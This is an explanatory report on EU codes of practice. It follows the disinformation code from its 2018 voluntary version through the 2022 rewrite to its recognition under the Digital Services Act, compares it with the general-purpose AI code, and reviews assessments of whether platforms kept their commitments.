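# EU codes of practice before the AI Act: the disinformation code, the Digital Services Act and the general-purpose AI code

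## What EU codes of practice are and how disinformation came to have one

An EU code of practice is a written set of voluntary commitments by companies on how they will run their services or build their products, usually made at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive body. Some codes have no law behind them, while others are tied to a law that binds the companies whether or not they sign. The disinformation code has moved from the first kind to the second. Online platforms and the advertising industry agreed the first version in 2018, when no EU law obliged them to act on disinformation. Since 1 July 2025, a heavily revised version has had a formal place under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on the duties of online platforms. That history makes it a natural precedent for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the GPAI code), which developers of AI models have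 been signing since 2025.

### Self-regulation, co-regulation and soft law

Self-regulation means that companies write and apply their own rules, with no legal consequence for breaking them. For example, an email provider decides what counts as spam and filters it for its own commercial reasons.

In co-regulation, a law sets duties and a code that industry helps to write fills in the details, under a regulator's supervision. The EU now handles deepfakes (images, video or audio generated or altered with AI) this way. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires labels on them, and a code separate from the general-purpose AI code sets out practical steps for meeting that duty. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), more than 180 organisations have signed the code, and public authorities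 enforce the duty.

Soft law is a looser term. It covers documents that set out how governments or companies ought to behave but that no court can enforce. One example is a guidance note on content moderation from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation that is separate from the EU and has more members. EU DisinfoLab (2026), a non-governmental organisation that studies disinformation, points out that all EU member states approved the note. They were free to ignore it afterwards. People often call voluntary codes soft law too. Digital Watch's *Best practices of self- and co-regulation of platforms* (2021) describes a workshop whose moderator used the term for Europe's codes on harmful content and thought them too weak to deal with extremism and disinformation.

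The Council of Europe's guidance note *Content Moderation* (2021) treats self-regulation and co-regulation as points on one continuum, from no state involvement to full regulation. It defines self-regulation as covering only what companies do "without government encouragement", which excludes any code that the Commission asked for. The Commission and the signatories nonetheless called the 2018 disinformation code self-regulatory, and they were right on the point that matters most for enforcement, because a company that broke its promises faced no legal penalty.

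A 2003 agreement between the EU's institutions ruled out self-regulation and co-regulation "where fundamental rights or important political options are at stake". That agreement has since lapsed, and the Council of Europe notes that the one that replaced it does not address the matter. A code on political falsehoods seems hard to reconcile with the old rule.

### A first attempt with hate speech

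The Commission's model for dealing with platforms came out of the terrorist bombings in Brussels in March 2016. Two days after the attack, EU justice and interior ministers announced that the Commission would work with technology companies on a code against online hate speech, to be ready by June. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube signed it on 31 May, as DW's *Tech firms fight hate speech* (2016) records. The four companies promised in the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Countering Illegal Hate Speech Online* to review most valid complaints about illegal hate speech in less than 24 hours and to take the material down where necessary.

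Online rights groups were furious. Fortune (2016) reported that they had not been included in the talks and thought the deal failed to protect free speech. The text partly explains their concern, because the companies agreed to check each complaint first against their own rules, and against national law only "where necessary".

Still, the hate speech code had two advantages that the disinformation code would lack. First, hate speech was already illegal, and a 2008 EU decision defined it as public incitement to violence or hatred against people because of their race, colour, religion, descent or origin. Second, outsiders could test the code's central promise, that companies would review complaints within a day. A network of organisations in different EU countries ran such tests in seven rounds between 2016 and 2022, according to the European Commission's page *The EU Code of conduct on countering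 illegal hate speech online*.

### Why disinformation got a code

The European Commission made its case for a disinformation code in *Tackling online disinformation*, a policy paper, or "communication", dated 26 April 2018. The paper defines disinformation as verifiably false or misleading information that is created and spread for economic gain or to deceive the public deliberately, and that may cause public harm. The definition excludes honest reporting errors, satire, parody and openly partisan commentary.

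Much disinformation is lawful. In most circumstances, a person can publish a false claim about a vaccine or a migration policy without committing an offence. The Commission accepted that freedom of expression generally protects legal content even when it is harmful, and that such content needs different treatment from illegal material, which platforms may have to remove. It added that the state's first duty in this area is to refrain from interference and censorship. A law ordering platforms to delete false statements would have been hard to reconcile with that duty. The Commission therefore focused instead on factors such as the advertising money these statements earn and the fake accounts that spread them.

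This argument rules out a ban on falsehoods, but not a binding law. Parliament and governments could have passed a law on advertising and fake accounts without restricting anyone's opinions, and the DSA later did something close to that. The Commission probably also chose a voluntary code for speed. It wanted a code by July 2018 and measurable effects by October, with elections to the European Parliament due the following May. The commissioner who had initiated the policy, writing in the Robert Schuman Foundation's *Europe and Disinformation*, tied the code to the protection of elections. A law would have taken longer; the DSA took almost two years from proposal to entry into force. Some national governments had also started on their own measures, including a draft French law, and the Commission argued that a cross-border problem needed a European response.

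The companies had reasons to cooperate. Four in five Europeans said they came across information they believed was false or misleading several times a month or more. The press had just revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had exploited social media users' personal data in election campaigns. The European Commission wrote that platforms had so far "failed to act proportionately". It thought self-regulation could help if companies carried it out properly and someone monitored them. If the results disappointed, it might propose further steps, "including actions of a regulatory nature", so the companies agreed to the voluntary code knowing that a law might follow.

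The results were disappointing, at least in part. According to the Commission's history of the code, it assessed the code's first period and then published guidance in May 2021 on how to fix the shortcomings. The old signatories and many new ones then rewrote the code, and 34 of them presented the new text on 16 June 2022. By then the law that the Commission had hinted at in 2018 was almost finished, and the drafters designed the new code to fit into it.

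### The Digital Services Act

The DSA entered into force in November 2022. Its heaviest duties fall on very large platforms, meaning online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. Article 34, in the text published by the Council of the European Union (2022), requires each of them to assess at least once a year the systemic risks that its service creates, meaning risks of society-wide harm such as the spread of illegal content or damage to fundamental rights, elections or public health. Article 35 then requires it to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce those risks, and lists joining a code of conduct as one option. Neither article uses the word "disinformation", but the duties cover it through the effects on elections and health and through a requirement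 to consider deliberate manipulation of the service. A platform can therefore be responsible for how its system spreads a false post even if the post is lawful. The Commission is the main supervisor of very large platforms and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover, according to its questions and answers on the law. The first platforms it designated had to comply from August 2023.

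The disinformation code's signatories applied in January 2025 for it to be recognised under this framework. The Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, endorsed the code on 13 February, and recognition took effect on 1 July. The text hardly changed, but from that date very large platforms had to have their commitments under the code independently audited. Twitter, one of the best-known signatories, had left in May 2023. Now called X, it is not among the 42 signatories that the *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* website lists for February 2025.

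### The general-purpose AI code

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. The AI Act has placed duties on the providers of these models since 2 August 2025. The GPAI code, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they meet those duties. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers, and one on safety and security for the few whose models are advanced enough to pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and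 OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

Independent experts drafted the general-purpose AI code, whereas the signatories of the disinformation code wrote it themselves and chose which of its commitments to accept. A platform might have signed the disinformation code in 2018 hoping to avoid legislation. When AI companies signed their code in 2025, the AI Act was already law, and the Commission offered them less paperwork and more legal certainty than they would get by proving compliance another way.

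However, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, could not enforce the rules against new models until 2 August 2026, and the original timetable gave models already on the market until August 2027. The EU then amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products, according to a European Commission press release of 31 July. It did not postpone the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, which began on 2 August 2026 as planned. The Omnibus also gave the office sole supervision of AI systems that form part of very large platforms, the National Law Review reports. Some companies therefore answer to the Commission under both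 the AI Act and the Digital Services Act for the same service.

### What a successful code needs

How would anyone know whether a code works? Paragraph 37 of the Council of Europe's guidance note lists the traits of self-regulation that has succeeded in other fields, and its drafters thought that the list could apply to co-regulation as well. A scheme needs measurable targets, public reporting, independent audits and sanctions. The details are stricter than this summary suggests:

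- The targets should be clear and objective, and someone independent should verify them.
- Public reporting should be mandatory.
- Auditors should examine whether companies keep to the code and, separately, whether the code is getting any closer to its goals.
- Companies that break the code should face "appropriate sanctions".

The drafters also wanted openness about the balance of power within a scheme, and independent oversight for as long as it runs.

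Separating the two audit questions matters because a company could keep every promise in a code while the problem grew. Elsewhere in the note, the drafters warn that the speed and number of deletions do not necessarily show that a measure is working.

The evidence for the four criteria is modest and comes mainly from a 2010 article on self-regulation in the food industry, where the changes companies promise are often easier to measure. A laboratory can measure the salt in a soup, but no comparable test exists for the amount of disinformation on a social network. The criteria are best read as sensible conditions for holding companies to their word, and a code that met all four could still fail.

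In July 2026, EU DisinfoLab assessed the disinformation code against paragraph 37 and found two faults. The first is that the code does not properly define success or failure, so companies report how many labels they applied or accounts they banned, which measures their activity rather than its effect. Preventing ten harmful incidents, for example, is an excellent result if only ten were coming, but a much weaker one if there were a hundred. The second is that the code has no mechanism for holding platforms to account when they break their promises. The first criticism is difficult to answer. The second is fair to the code's own text, but Article 37 of the DSA now requires very large platforms to pay for a yearly audit of their commitments.

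### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 May 2016 | Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube sign the hate speech code |
| 2018 | Platforms and the advertising industry agree the first disinformation code |
| May 2021 | The Commission publishes guidance on strengthening the disinformation code |
| 16 June 2022 | 34 signatories present the rewritten disinformation code |
| May 2023 | Twitter leaves the disinformation code |
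| 13 February 2025 | The Commission and the European Board for Digital Services endorse the disinformation code as a DSA code of conduct |
| 1 July 2025 | That recognition takes effect |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the GPAI code |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models begin, on the original date |

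## What signatories promised in 2018 and in 2022

A commitment in an EU code is a numbered promise that a company accepts when it signs. Some commitments are easy to check and others are nearly impossible. If a video platform promises only to support fact-checkers, a single small grant or an afternoon's training would keep the promise. A promise to publish, every six months, the number of videos in each EU country that the platform labelled after a fact-check is easier to check, because it specifies an action, a place, an interval and a piece of evidence. Anyone can see whether the figures appear, and the Slovak regulator can compare the Slovak figure with what people in Slovakia find on the service.

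In 2018 the signatories of the disinformation code also promised to hold an annual event for academics, fact-checkers and industry. This promise was easy to check, but keeping it would have little effect on people who made a living from false stories.

### The 2018 code

In May 2018, the Commission convened a working group of large platforms and advertising bodies, which wrote the code. It also convened a Sounding Board of representatives of the media, civil society, fact-checkers and academia, which could only advise. The resulting *EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* has 15 commitments in five areas, followed by six numbered paragraphs on reporting.

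| Area | Commitments | What signatories promised |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising placements | 1 | To disrupt the advertising income of those who, for example, misrepresent who they are |
| Political and issue-based advertising | 2–4 | To keep ads distinct from editorial content, disclose political ads and work towards disclosing issue-based ones |
| Integrity of services | 5–6 | To have policies on identity and automated accounts |
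| Consumers | 7–11 | To invest in tools that help people judge news, give priority to authoritative information and support media literacy |
| Researchers | 12–15 | To support and not obstruct research, and to hold the annual event |

The first signatories, on 16 October 2018, were Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla (the maker of the Firefox browser), a trade association for online platforms, and several associations of advertisers and advertising agencies. Microsoft joined in May 2019 and TikTok in June 2020, according to the European Commission. The associations' signatures did not bind their members.

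Much of the wording let signatories decide what keeping a promise involved. In Commitment 3 they agreed to disclose political ads publicly, and added that the information "could include actual sponsor identity and amounts spent". A register that showed neither would arguably have complied. In Commitment 4 they promised to "use reasonable efforts towards devising approaches to publicly disclose" issue-based ads, which are paid messages about a social question such as immigration rather than about a candidate. A company that tried and failed to devise an approach could therefore disclose nothing and still keep its promise. In Commitment 12 they promised to share data with researchers "if relevant and possible".

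Some looseness was unavoidable, because a browser maker, a search engine and an association of advertising agencies cannot all promise the same thing. The drafters were also wary of pushing platforms into censorship, so the code says that signatories should not delete lawful content solely because someone thinks it is false. Neither reason explains why the code made it optional to name the sponsor of an election advertisement.

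Each company also chose which commitments to accept. The sign-up form for the *EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* had space to list them, along with next steps and milestones. Twitter was the only platform to decline any. It left out Commitment 7, on tools to help people judge doubtful news, and Commitment 8, on giving priority to authoritative information. A signatory could drop a commitment later by notifying the Commission and the other signatories. The only penalty for breaking one was that the others could discuss the matter and eventually invite the signatory to leave.

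### How outsiders judged it

In July 2018 the Sounding Board asked for concrete commitments, "clarity on who commits to what", measurable indicators and some form of redress for breaches, as the European Commission (2018) reported at the time. It gave its opinion of the code on 24 September, two days before publication, when its members could judge only the text because nobody had yet carried it out. *The Sounding Board's Unanimous Final Opinion on the So-Called Code of Practice* (2018) found "no clear and meaningful commitments, no measurable objectives or KPIs" (key performance indicators), and no means of enforcement. It also denied that the code was self-regulation, because the EU definition it cited requires companies that regulate themselves to monitor and enforce their own rules.

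The drafters replied that they had followed the recommendation of the Commission's expert group to try a non-regulatory approach first. AIM, the European association of brand owners, published their reply in the *Statement of the Working Group on the Code of Practice*. It is a reasonable defence of having a voluntary code, but it does not address the complaint that nobody would be able to tell whether this one had worked.

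The European Regulators Group for Audiovisual Media Services (ERGA), which brings together the national broadcasting regulators and advises the Commission, made the first serious attempt to check what the platforms had done (ERGA, 2020). Facebook, Google and Twitter had published reports in October 2019 on their own first year under the code, and regulators in 13 countries tried to check those reports against what they could see at home. They consulted fact-checkers, universities and consumer groups, tried out the platforms' tools through ordinary user accounts, and answered a common list of questions. Most of the work concerned the promises to consumers and researchers. Only the regulators in Italy and Germany examined advertising placements, and those in Germany, Hungary, Poland and the United Kingdom examined political advertising.

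A lack of data almost defeated the exercise. The companies' reports contained very few national figures. ERGA and the Commission wrote to the platforms in November 2019 with specific questions for each country, and got generic answers. On advertising placements the regulators had no dataset at all. They made what checks they could, and some of the results were awkward for the platforms:

- The Slovak regulator found that two of Google's news features were not available in Slovakia, although Google had reported that they were.
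- Twitter's archive of political ads was out of action for the two weeks before Poland's election in October 2019 and came back immediately after polling day.
- In Germany, an expert working for the regulators found that the "paid for by" notice on a political ad disappeared when a Facebook user shared it.

These were small samples. The Polish regulator, for instance, monitored about 80 ads over five days.

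ERGA also found that the signatories had never appointed an independent organisation to review their annual reports, as they had promised to do. The promise was one of the easiest in the code to check, because an outsider only had to ask for the reviewer's name, but its precise wording did not prevent the breach. The EU's auditors later reported that the signatories had no common representative and had struggled to agree on how to run the review or who should do it. ERGA recommended a move to co-regulation, with clear reporting duties and a formal means of enforcing the code.

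The European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020), which its staff published that September, draws on the companies' reports, ERGA's findings, a consultancy's interviews and surveys, and a report on the 2019 European elections. It credits the signatories with real changes. Before those elections, the main platforms labelled political ads and opened searchable archives of them for the first time in the EU. Facebook alone carried some 444,000 political ads in the EU between March and September 2019, and outsiders could look up who had bought many of them.

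The staff found weaknesses elsewhere. Facebook reported that it had disabled 2.19 billion fake accounts in the first quarter of 2019, but companies gave such figures for the whole world, so nobody could tell how they applied to Europe. Some of the policies behind the advertising figures dealt with ordinary commercial deception rather than disinformation. Only Facebook had produced a definition of issue-based advertising, though other platforms had also promised to work on one. No individual brand had joined the code. The staff called the lack of meaningful indicators and of data for independent evaluation "a fundamental shortcoming of the current Code".

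The assessment found more progress on the promises about advertising and fake accounts than on those about consumers and researchers. The Commission had focused on advertising and fake accounts, which mattered most for the elections, when it monitored Facebook, Google and Twitter monthly from January to May 2019. Its close attention may have mattered as much as the code's wording, though the approaching elections also gave the platforms their own reasons to act.

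The last of the official reviews, the European Court of Auditors' *Disinformation affecting the EU* (2021), covers the code as part of a wider audit of EU policy up to September 2020. The auditors read the documentation and interviewed officials, platforms, fact-checkers and academics. They found that signatories reported only outputs, such as the number of ads rejected or accounts removed. These figures were of limited use because they had no baseline and the Commission could not verify them. Google, for example, said that it had blocked or removed more than 82.5 million ads related to COVID-19 in the first eight months of 2020, while Twitter said that it had not found a single promoted tweet containing misinformation. Twitter may have had far less of a problem, or the companies may have been counting different things. The auditors also blamed the Commission for not yet giving signatories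 a new reporting template or better indicators. Overall, they concluded that the code had failed to make platforms accountable.

The four verdicts agree, but they are not fully independent. The Commission's staff relied on ERGA, and the auditors cited both of them as well as the Sounding Board. ERGA did most of the checking on the ground, in a limited number of countries. But the central complaint, that outsiders could not check the companies' claims, hardly needs a large sample, because regulators asked for the data and did not get it.

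### The Commission's instructions for a rewrite

On 26 May 2021 the Commission issued guidance on what it expected of a new code. The guidance was not binding, but the Commission had proposed the DSA in December 2020, and it told very large platforms that a stronger code would help them prepare for the duties to come.

Much of the guidance responds to faults the assessors had found. The European Commission (2021) asked for a common reporting template with figures for every member state, and for reports every six months from widely used services with a higher risk of spreading disinformation. It drew on its experience in the pandemic, when platforms sent it monthly reports on false claims about COVID-19 but it often could not tell whether a company had acted in all countries and languages. The Commission also wanted payment services, crowdfunding sites and individual brands to join, since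 people who produce disinformation receive money through all of them. A signatory that declined a commitment relevant to its service would have to justify its decision publicly.

The guidance also distinguishes two kinds of indicator, which the Commission's consultants had proposed a year earlier. Service-level indicators measure a company's own actions and their results, such as how many staff it employs to counter disinformation, or how often users shared a post before and after a fact-checker rated it false. Structural indicators are meant to measure how much disinformation is circulating. For these, the consultants suggested recruiting a representative panel in each country whose members would let researchers monitor the news they read online. Researchers could then work out how much of it came from reliable sources and how much from sources known to publish falsehoods. If the share from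 sources known to publish falsehoods fell after the code took effect, that would be some evidence that the code was working, although a panel alone could not show that the code was the cause.

Finally, the Commission widened the code's scope. The 2018 definition of disinformation required an intention to deceive or to make money. The pandemic had shown that false claims shared in good faith can also do serious damage, so the Commission's guidance added such claims where the public harm is significant. It also added influence operations and foreign interference. The signatories adopted this wider scope in 2022.

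### The 2022 code

By the European Commission's count, the 2022 code has 44 commitments and 128 measures, which are specific actions to carry out the commitments. Most measures come with a reporting requirement, which may be a "qualitative reporting element", where the company describes what it has done, or a service-level indicator, where it gives a figure. Fact-checking, which the 2018 code had mentioned mainly in passing, got its own chapter. The 34 signatories at the launch included fact-checkers and civil society groups, so some signatories had an interest in seeing the others meet their commitments.

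Signatories had six months to carry out their commitments and one more month to report. The first reports arrived in early 2023. Very large platforms then had to report every six months and other signatories once a year.

A new website and a new committee support this routine. On the website, the Transparency Centre, signatories publish their reports and the policies they use to carry out each commitment. The Commission chairs the Task-force, a permanent committee that keeps the code up to date. Its members are the signatories, ERGA, the EU's diplomatic service and the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-backed network of fact-checkers and researchers. The commitment on structural indicators was weaker. Signatories promised only to work towards them, and have since published a first set.

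Each company's subscription document lists which of the code's commitments and measures it accepts and which of its services they cover. Google, for example, signed for Search, YouTube and its advertising business. Smaller companies may propose lighter measures that suit their size. A company that declines a commitment or measure because it is not "relevant or pertinent" to its services must explain why.

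The weak point is that the company itself judges what is relevant. The current text of the *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* also lets signatories drop promises that are no longer "relevant, pertinent and practicable", and "practicable" could be read broadly. A company must discuss the change with the Task-force first, but the text gives the Task-force no veto. Several large platforms shortened their lists of promises in January 2025.

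The 2018 promises were vague, and nearly every platform accepted all of them. The 2022 promises were much more exact, but a company could leave out any it disliked, so signatories kept much of their discretion. Exact wording may even encourage refusals, because publishing figures for 27 countries takes staff time and may prove embarrassing, while a promise to make reasonable efforts is easy to accept. The GPAI code offers a coarser choice, in that a developer can sign one chapter and leave out the others, as xAI did.

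### Demonetisation, from promise to figure

The promise to cut off the advertising income of people who spread disinformation, known as demonetisation, shows how the drafting changed.

| Text | What it asks of signatories |
|---|---|
| 2018, Commitment 1 | To "disrupt advertising and monetization incentives for relevant behaviours", such as misrepresenting oneself |
| 2021 guidance | To bar from revenue-sharing programmes those who "systematically post content debunked as disinformation" |
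| 2022, Measure 1.2 | To tighten the entry rules for such programmes and bar those who systematically break the company's policies against disinformation |
| 2022, indicator for Measure 1.2 | To report the number of policy reviews or updates, and the number of accounts or domains barred in each member state |

The 2018 wording allowed a company to stop advertising on sites that posed as well-known newspapers but continue advertising on sites that published falsehoods under their own names. The Commission's staff found that platforms had acted mainly against the imposters, which they called "low-hanging fruit". The 2022 version covers both kinds of site and specifies which programmes the company must tighten. It also requires a figure for each country; in 2019, the Italian and German regulators received none.

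However, the signatories promised less than the Commission had asked for in its guidance. The Commission wanted platforms to bar people whose content had been debunked, which refers to the findings of fact-checkers. The signatories agreed instead to bar people who break the platform's own policies, so a company with a narrow policy will find few offenders and can truthfully report a low number.

The indicator has weaknesses too. The number of policy reviews is almost uninformative, since a company can review a policy and leave it unchanged. The number of barred accounts is more useful, but it does not show how much money still gets through. In its guidance, the Commission cited an estimate by the Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites, that disinformation sites aimed at Europe earned about $76 million a year from advertising. The signatories evidently saw the gap, since Measure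 1.1 commits them to set up a working group on how to report the volume of advertising that supports disinformation, and to present a recommendation within six months. That volume would be the most informative figure, but they promised only to devise a way to report it, much as they promised in 2018 to devise an approach to issue-based advertising.

### Why the code now has 43 commitments

The Commission's page on the 2022 code gives 44 commitments, while the code's website now gives 43. Both give 128 measures. The number of commitments changed during preparations for the code's recognition under the DSA. According to its title page, the *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* was amended in October 2024.

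The missing promise is most probably Commitment 44, the last in the 2022 text, in which very large platforms agreed to pay for independent audits of their compliance. That voluntary promise became redundant once recognition of the code made the audits a legal duty.

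## Whether signatories kept their promises

A platform that promised to label false videos could claim to have kept its promise for three reasons. It might have published how many labels it applied in each EU country. It might actually have applied them, so that people in Slovakia see a warning when they open a false video. Or people in Slovakia might now watch fewer false videos, which was the purpose of the promise.

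The evidence is weakest on the most important question, which is whether the code reduced disinformation. Researchers have read the platforms' reports closely and found large gaps in them. Fact-checkers and academics have described their dealings with the platforms as anything from excellent to very poor. Two projects have measured how much disinformation people find or see on several platforms, but neither shows that the code lowered the amount.

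### What the platforms reported

The first reports under the 2022 code, published in early 2023, ran to 859 pages for five companies. *But did they really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024) assessed them measure by measure. Two people independently judged whether a company had supplied the text and figures the code calls for, and graded its answer from 1 (poor) to 3 (good). The lead authors settled any disagreements.

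| Company | Measures with missing or inadequate text | Measures with missing or unsuitable figures | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 44% | 53% | 2.1 |
| TikTok | 43% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Meta | 52% | 65% | 2.0 |
| Microsoft | 54% | 59% | 1.9 |
| Twitter | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |

Twitter submitted many empty sections and some text that it seemed to have copied from its website, and it left the code a few months later. The other four companies scored so similarly that their order means little.

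Some answers did not address the question. Asked about tools for media literacy, Instagram described a campaign that taught young people about privacy settings and screen time. Other answers contained doubtful figures. TikTok reported that fake accounts amounted to 0.0067% of its monthly users, while Meta put the share on its platforms at around 5%. Microsoft reported how many fake followers it had found on LinkedIn by counting the fake accounts that followed anyone, so an account that followed 500 people counted once.

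The companies did worst on their promises to researchers, with an average grade of 1.6, and next worst on those to fact-checkers, with 1.7. They did best on political advertising, with 2.2, although three of the five had opted out of most of that chapter. Those three said they banned political ads, but Mündges and Park did not test whether the bans worked.

They also did not systematically check whether the rest of the reports were true, so a company could in principle have scored a 3 with invented figures, or a 1 for good work it described badly.

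The September 2023 reports were more complete and relevant than the first set, according to early analysis noted in *Platforms' Implementation of the CoP Commitments on Media Literacy, Research and Fact-checking* (Cesarini, Ginsborg and colleagues, 2024). The paper also describes the reports as laborious to assess, since the template has 152 items, of which 110 are descriptions and 42 are figures. Cesarini, Ginsborg and their colleagues belong to the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), which sits on the code's Task-force.

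EDMO's next assessment, *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Botan and Meyer, 2025), covers January to June 2024. It examines how seven services reported on eight of the code's commitments on users, researchers and fact-checkers: Facebook, Instagram, Google Search, YouTube, Bing, LinkedIn and TikTok. Two reviewers checked each service's report against a standard list of questions and, where they could, against outside sources. They then graded the four companies that own these services low, partial or high on each commitment.

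Of the 32 grades in Botan and Meyer's overview, four are high, 16 are partial and 12 are low. They call these grades "compliance", but the grades mostly reflect how complete and checkable a company's report was. Microsoft got a low grade on all eight commitments, though Botan and Meyer advise readers to consider the particular risks of its services.

The grades are also rough. TikTok gets a high grade for media literacy in the overview but a partial one in the detailed chapter. *Accountability in name only* (Botan, 2026) gives Google a partial grade for its cooperation with fact-checkers, while the earlier assessment gave it a high one. Botan also read a later round of reports, which may explain the change.

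That later round, the platforms' fifth, covered July to December 2024, according to the European Commission. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), an association of more than 60 fact-checking organisations, reviewed it in *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025). It found that Google Search and YouTube had written "not subscribed" in the chapter on fact-checking. They had dropped those promises only in January 2025. Most of the promises still applied during those six months, but Google did not file the account it had promised for that period.

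### What fact-checkers and researchers experienced

To find out whether companies kept their promises, EDMO asked the people who were supposed to benefit. Botan and Meyer surveyed 91 experts in 25 countries between December 2024 and February 2025. Together they had 103 collaborations with the platforms or tools to assess, of which 63 involved Facebook or Instagram and only one involved LinkedIn, so the survey covers Meta much more than Microsoft. Botan and Meyer use "effectiveness" to mean the experts' opinion of what they received, not any effect on disinformation.

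The survey sometimes contradicts the grades for reporting. The clearest case is the promise to give researchers access to data that contains no personal information:

| Company | Grade for its report | Mentions of its tools | Researchers' overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Partial | 17 | Excellent |
| Google | Partial | 7 | Good |
| TikTok | High | 2 | Poor |
| Microsoft | Low | 0 | Very poor |

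TikTok had documented its research interface well and published the number of applications from each country. But a researcher who used the interface said its data were poor and did not match what researchers could collect directly from the site. The sample is too small to establish how good TikTok's data are, but it shows that a company can get a high grade for describing a tool that a user finds disappointing.

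Meta's excellent rating needs qualifying too. In EDMO's previous survey, which covered the first half of 2023, Cesarini and colleagues found that researchers widely used only one tool, Meta's CrowdTangle, which tracked how posts spread. Meta announced that it would close CrowdTangle in August 2024 and replaced it with the Meta Content Library. EFCSN considers the new tool's data better in some respects, but says the tool lacks a usable interface for automated searches and does not show whether a post has been fact-checked.

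EFCSN's review is the most specific evidence on fact-checking. Some of its members earn money from the platforms' programmes, so they have a financial interest in seeing those programmes grow. Still, many of its points are easy to check:

- **Meta** had agreements with 29 fact-checking organisations covering every EU country except Malta. EFCSN calls the programme "best-in-class in many respects", but objects that fact-checkers may not rate what politicians say.
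- **TikTok** also paid fact-checkers, but used their work behind the scenes to help its moderators. In most cases, fewer than 1% of the videos it removed came down because of a fact-check.
- **YouTube** had done nothing to show users fact-checks, in EFCSN's view. In an earlier report it had listed agreements with "EU-based" organisations that worked in countries such as Myanmar and Brazil.
- **Google Search** showed summaries of fact-checks more than 120 million times every six months in the EU. Fact-checkers supplied them for free. Google announced in June 2025 that it would end the feature.
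- **Microsoft** had cited a subscription to the news agency AFP 41 times in an earlier report as evidence of cooperation with fact-checkers. In its latest report it named no partners for Bing.

These examples show a more serious problem than vague reporting, because subscribing to a newswire is not the same as running a fact-checking programme.

Even fact-checkers with a working agreement seldom learn what happens to their findings. Botan's study uses answers from 41 fact-checkers in 21 countries, apparently the same ones who answered EDMO's survey. Many could not tell whether their work had led to a label or made a post less visible. One praised Meta's programme but said that yearly contracts made it hard to keep a team together. Botan concludes that much of the cooperation is for show. This may be too harsh on Meta. Most of the respondents with agreements belonged to its programme, and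 they generally rated it good or fair.

Few outsiders have compared the platforms' promises with what appeared on them. EDMO's German-Austrian hub, GADMO, did so for Meta and TikTok during the 2024 European elections and that year's state elections in Saxony and Thuringia. Its *CoP Monitor 2024 Published* reports deepfakes that defamed political opponents, and calls to vote that appeared on platforms that officially banned political advertising. Cases like these show that a policy sometimes fails, but not how often.

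DE FACTO, EDMO's French hub, extended the monitoring with its first *Annual report on compliance with the Code of Practice against Disinformation*, which covers September 2024 to June 2025. All these assessments therefore cover the period before the code became part of the DSA framework in July 2025. By then the main platforms had already scaled back their promises, according to Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*.

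### Activity and impact

Even a completely honest report could mislead readers, because companies mostly count their own activity. EU DisinfoLab would instead judge impact by the reach, revenue and influence of the people who spread disinformation. To illustrate how much the two measures can differ, suppose a platform counts its labels every six months and someone also knows how many false videos it carries.

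| | Spring | Autumn | Next spring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels applied | 1,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
| False videos on the platform | 10,000 | 40,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of false videos with a label | 10% | 5% | 25% |
| False videos without a label | 9,000 | 38,000 | 1,500 |

The rows after the first show that the platform did worst in autumn, when it doubled its labels, and best the next spring. The platform's report would include only the first row, which would suggest the opposite. Counts of removed posts or banned accounts have the same weakness, because a rising count may mean better enforcement or more violations.

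The number of items that LinkedIn's fact-checkers reviewed fell from 252 in its first report to 146 and then 106 in the last two that EFCSN examined. EFCSN regards the decline as a problem, but it could also mean that LinkedIn had less suspicious content to send them. The count alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

Facebook reported that it had used about 150,000 fact-checking articles to label more than 27 million pieces of content in the EU in the second half of 2024. That is roughly 180 labels per article, which shows that software can apply a single fact-check to many posts. But nobody outside the company knows how many false posts went unlabelled, or how many people saw the labelled posts before the labels appeared.

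The platforms do publish how often users decide not to share a post after seeing a warning, which comes closer to measuring impact. When Facebook warned users that fact-checkers had rated a post false or misleading, they gave up on sharing it 47% of the time, compared with 46% on Instagram. On TikTok, about 32% of users in the EU did not share a video after seeing a warning that its content was unverified. EFCSN takes Meta's figures as proof that the warnings work.

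The warnings probably have some effect, but these percentages overstate it. Some people would abandon a share whenever a pop-up interrupted them, whatever it said. If 30% would do so, Facebook's fact-check would account for 17 of the 47 percentage points. Platforms could measure the warnings' effect by showing a neutral pop-up to a random group of users and comparing the results.

AI developers could run into the same difficulty under the GPAI code. If a developer reports how many safety tests it ran, readers still do not know how likely the model is to cause serious harm. Measuring impact may be even harder for AI, because false posts are common enough for researchers to sample, while some of the harms that most worry AI regulators are rare or have never happened.

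### How much disinformation people see

Work on the structural indicators, the code's planned measures of how much disinformation is circulating, went slowly. EDMO proposed six in September 2022, but by December the working group had not agreed on them, because the platforms' data did not allow satisfactory comparisons, according to EDMO (2023). The platforms then paid the company TrustLab to try out two of the six.

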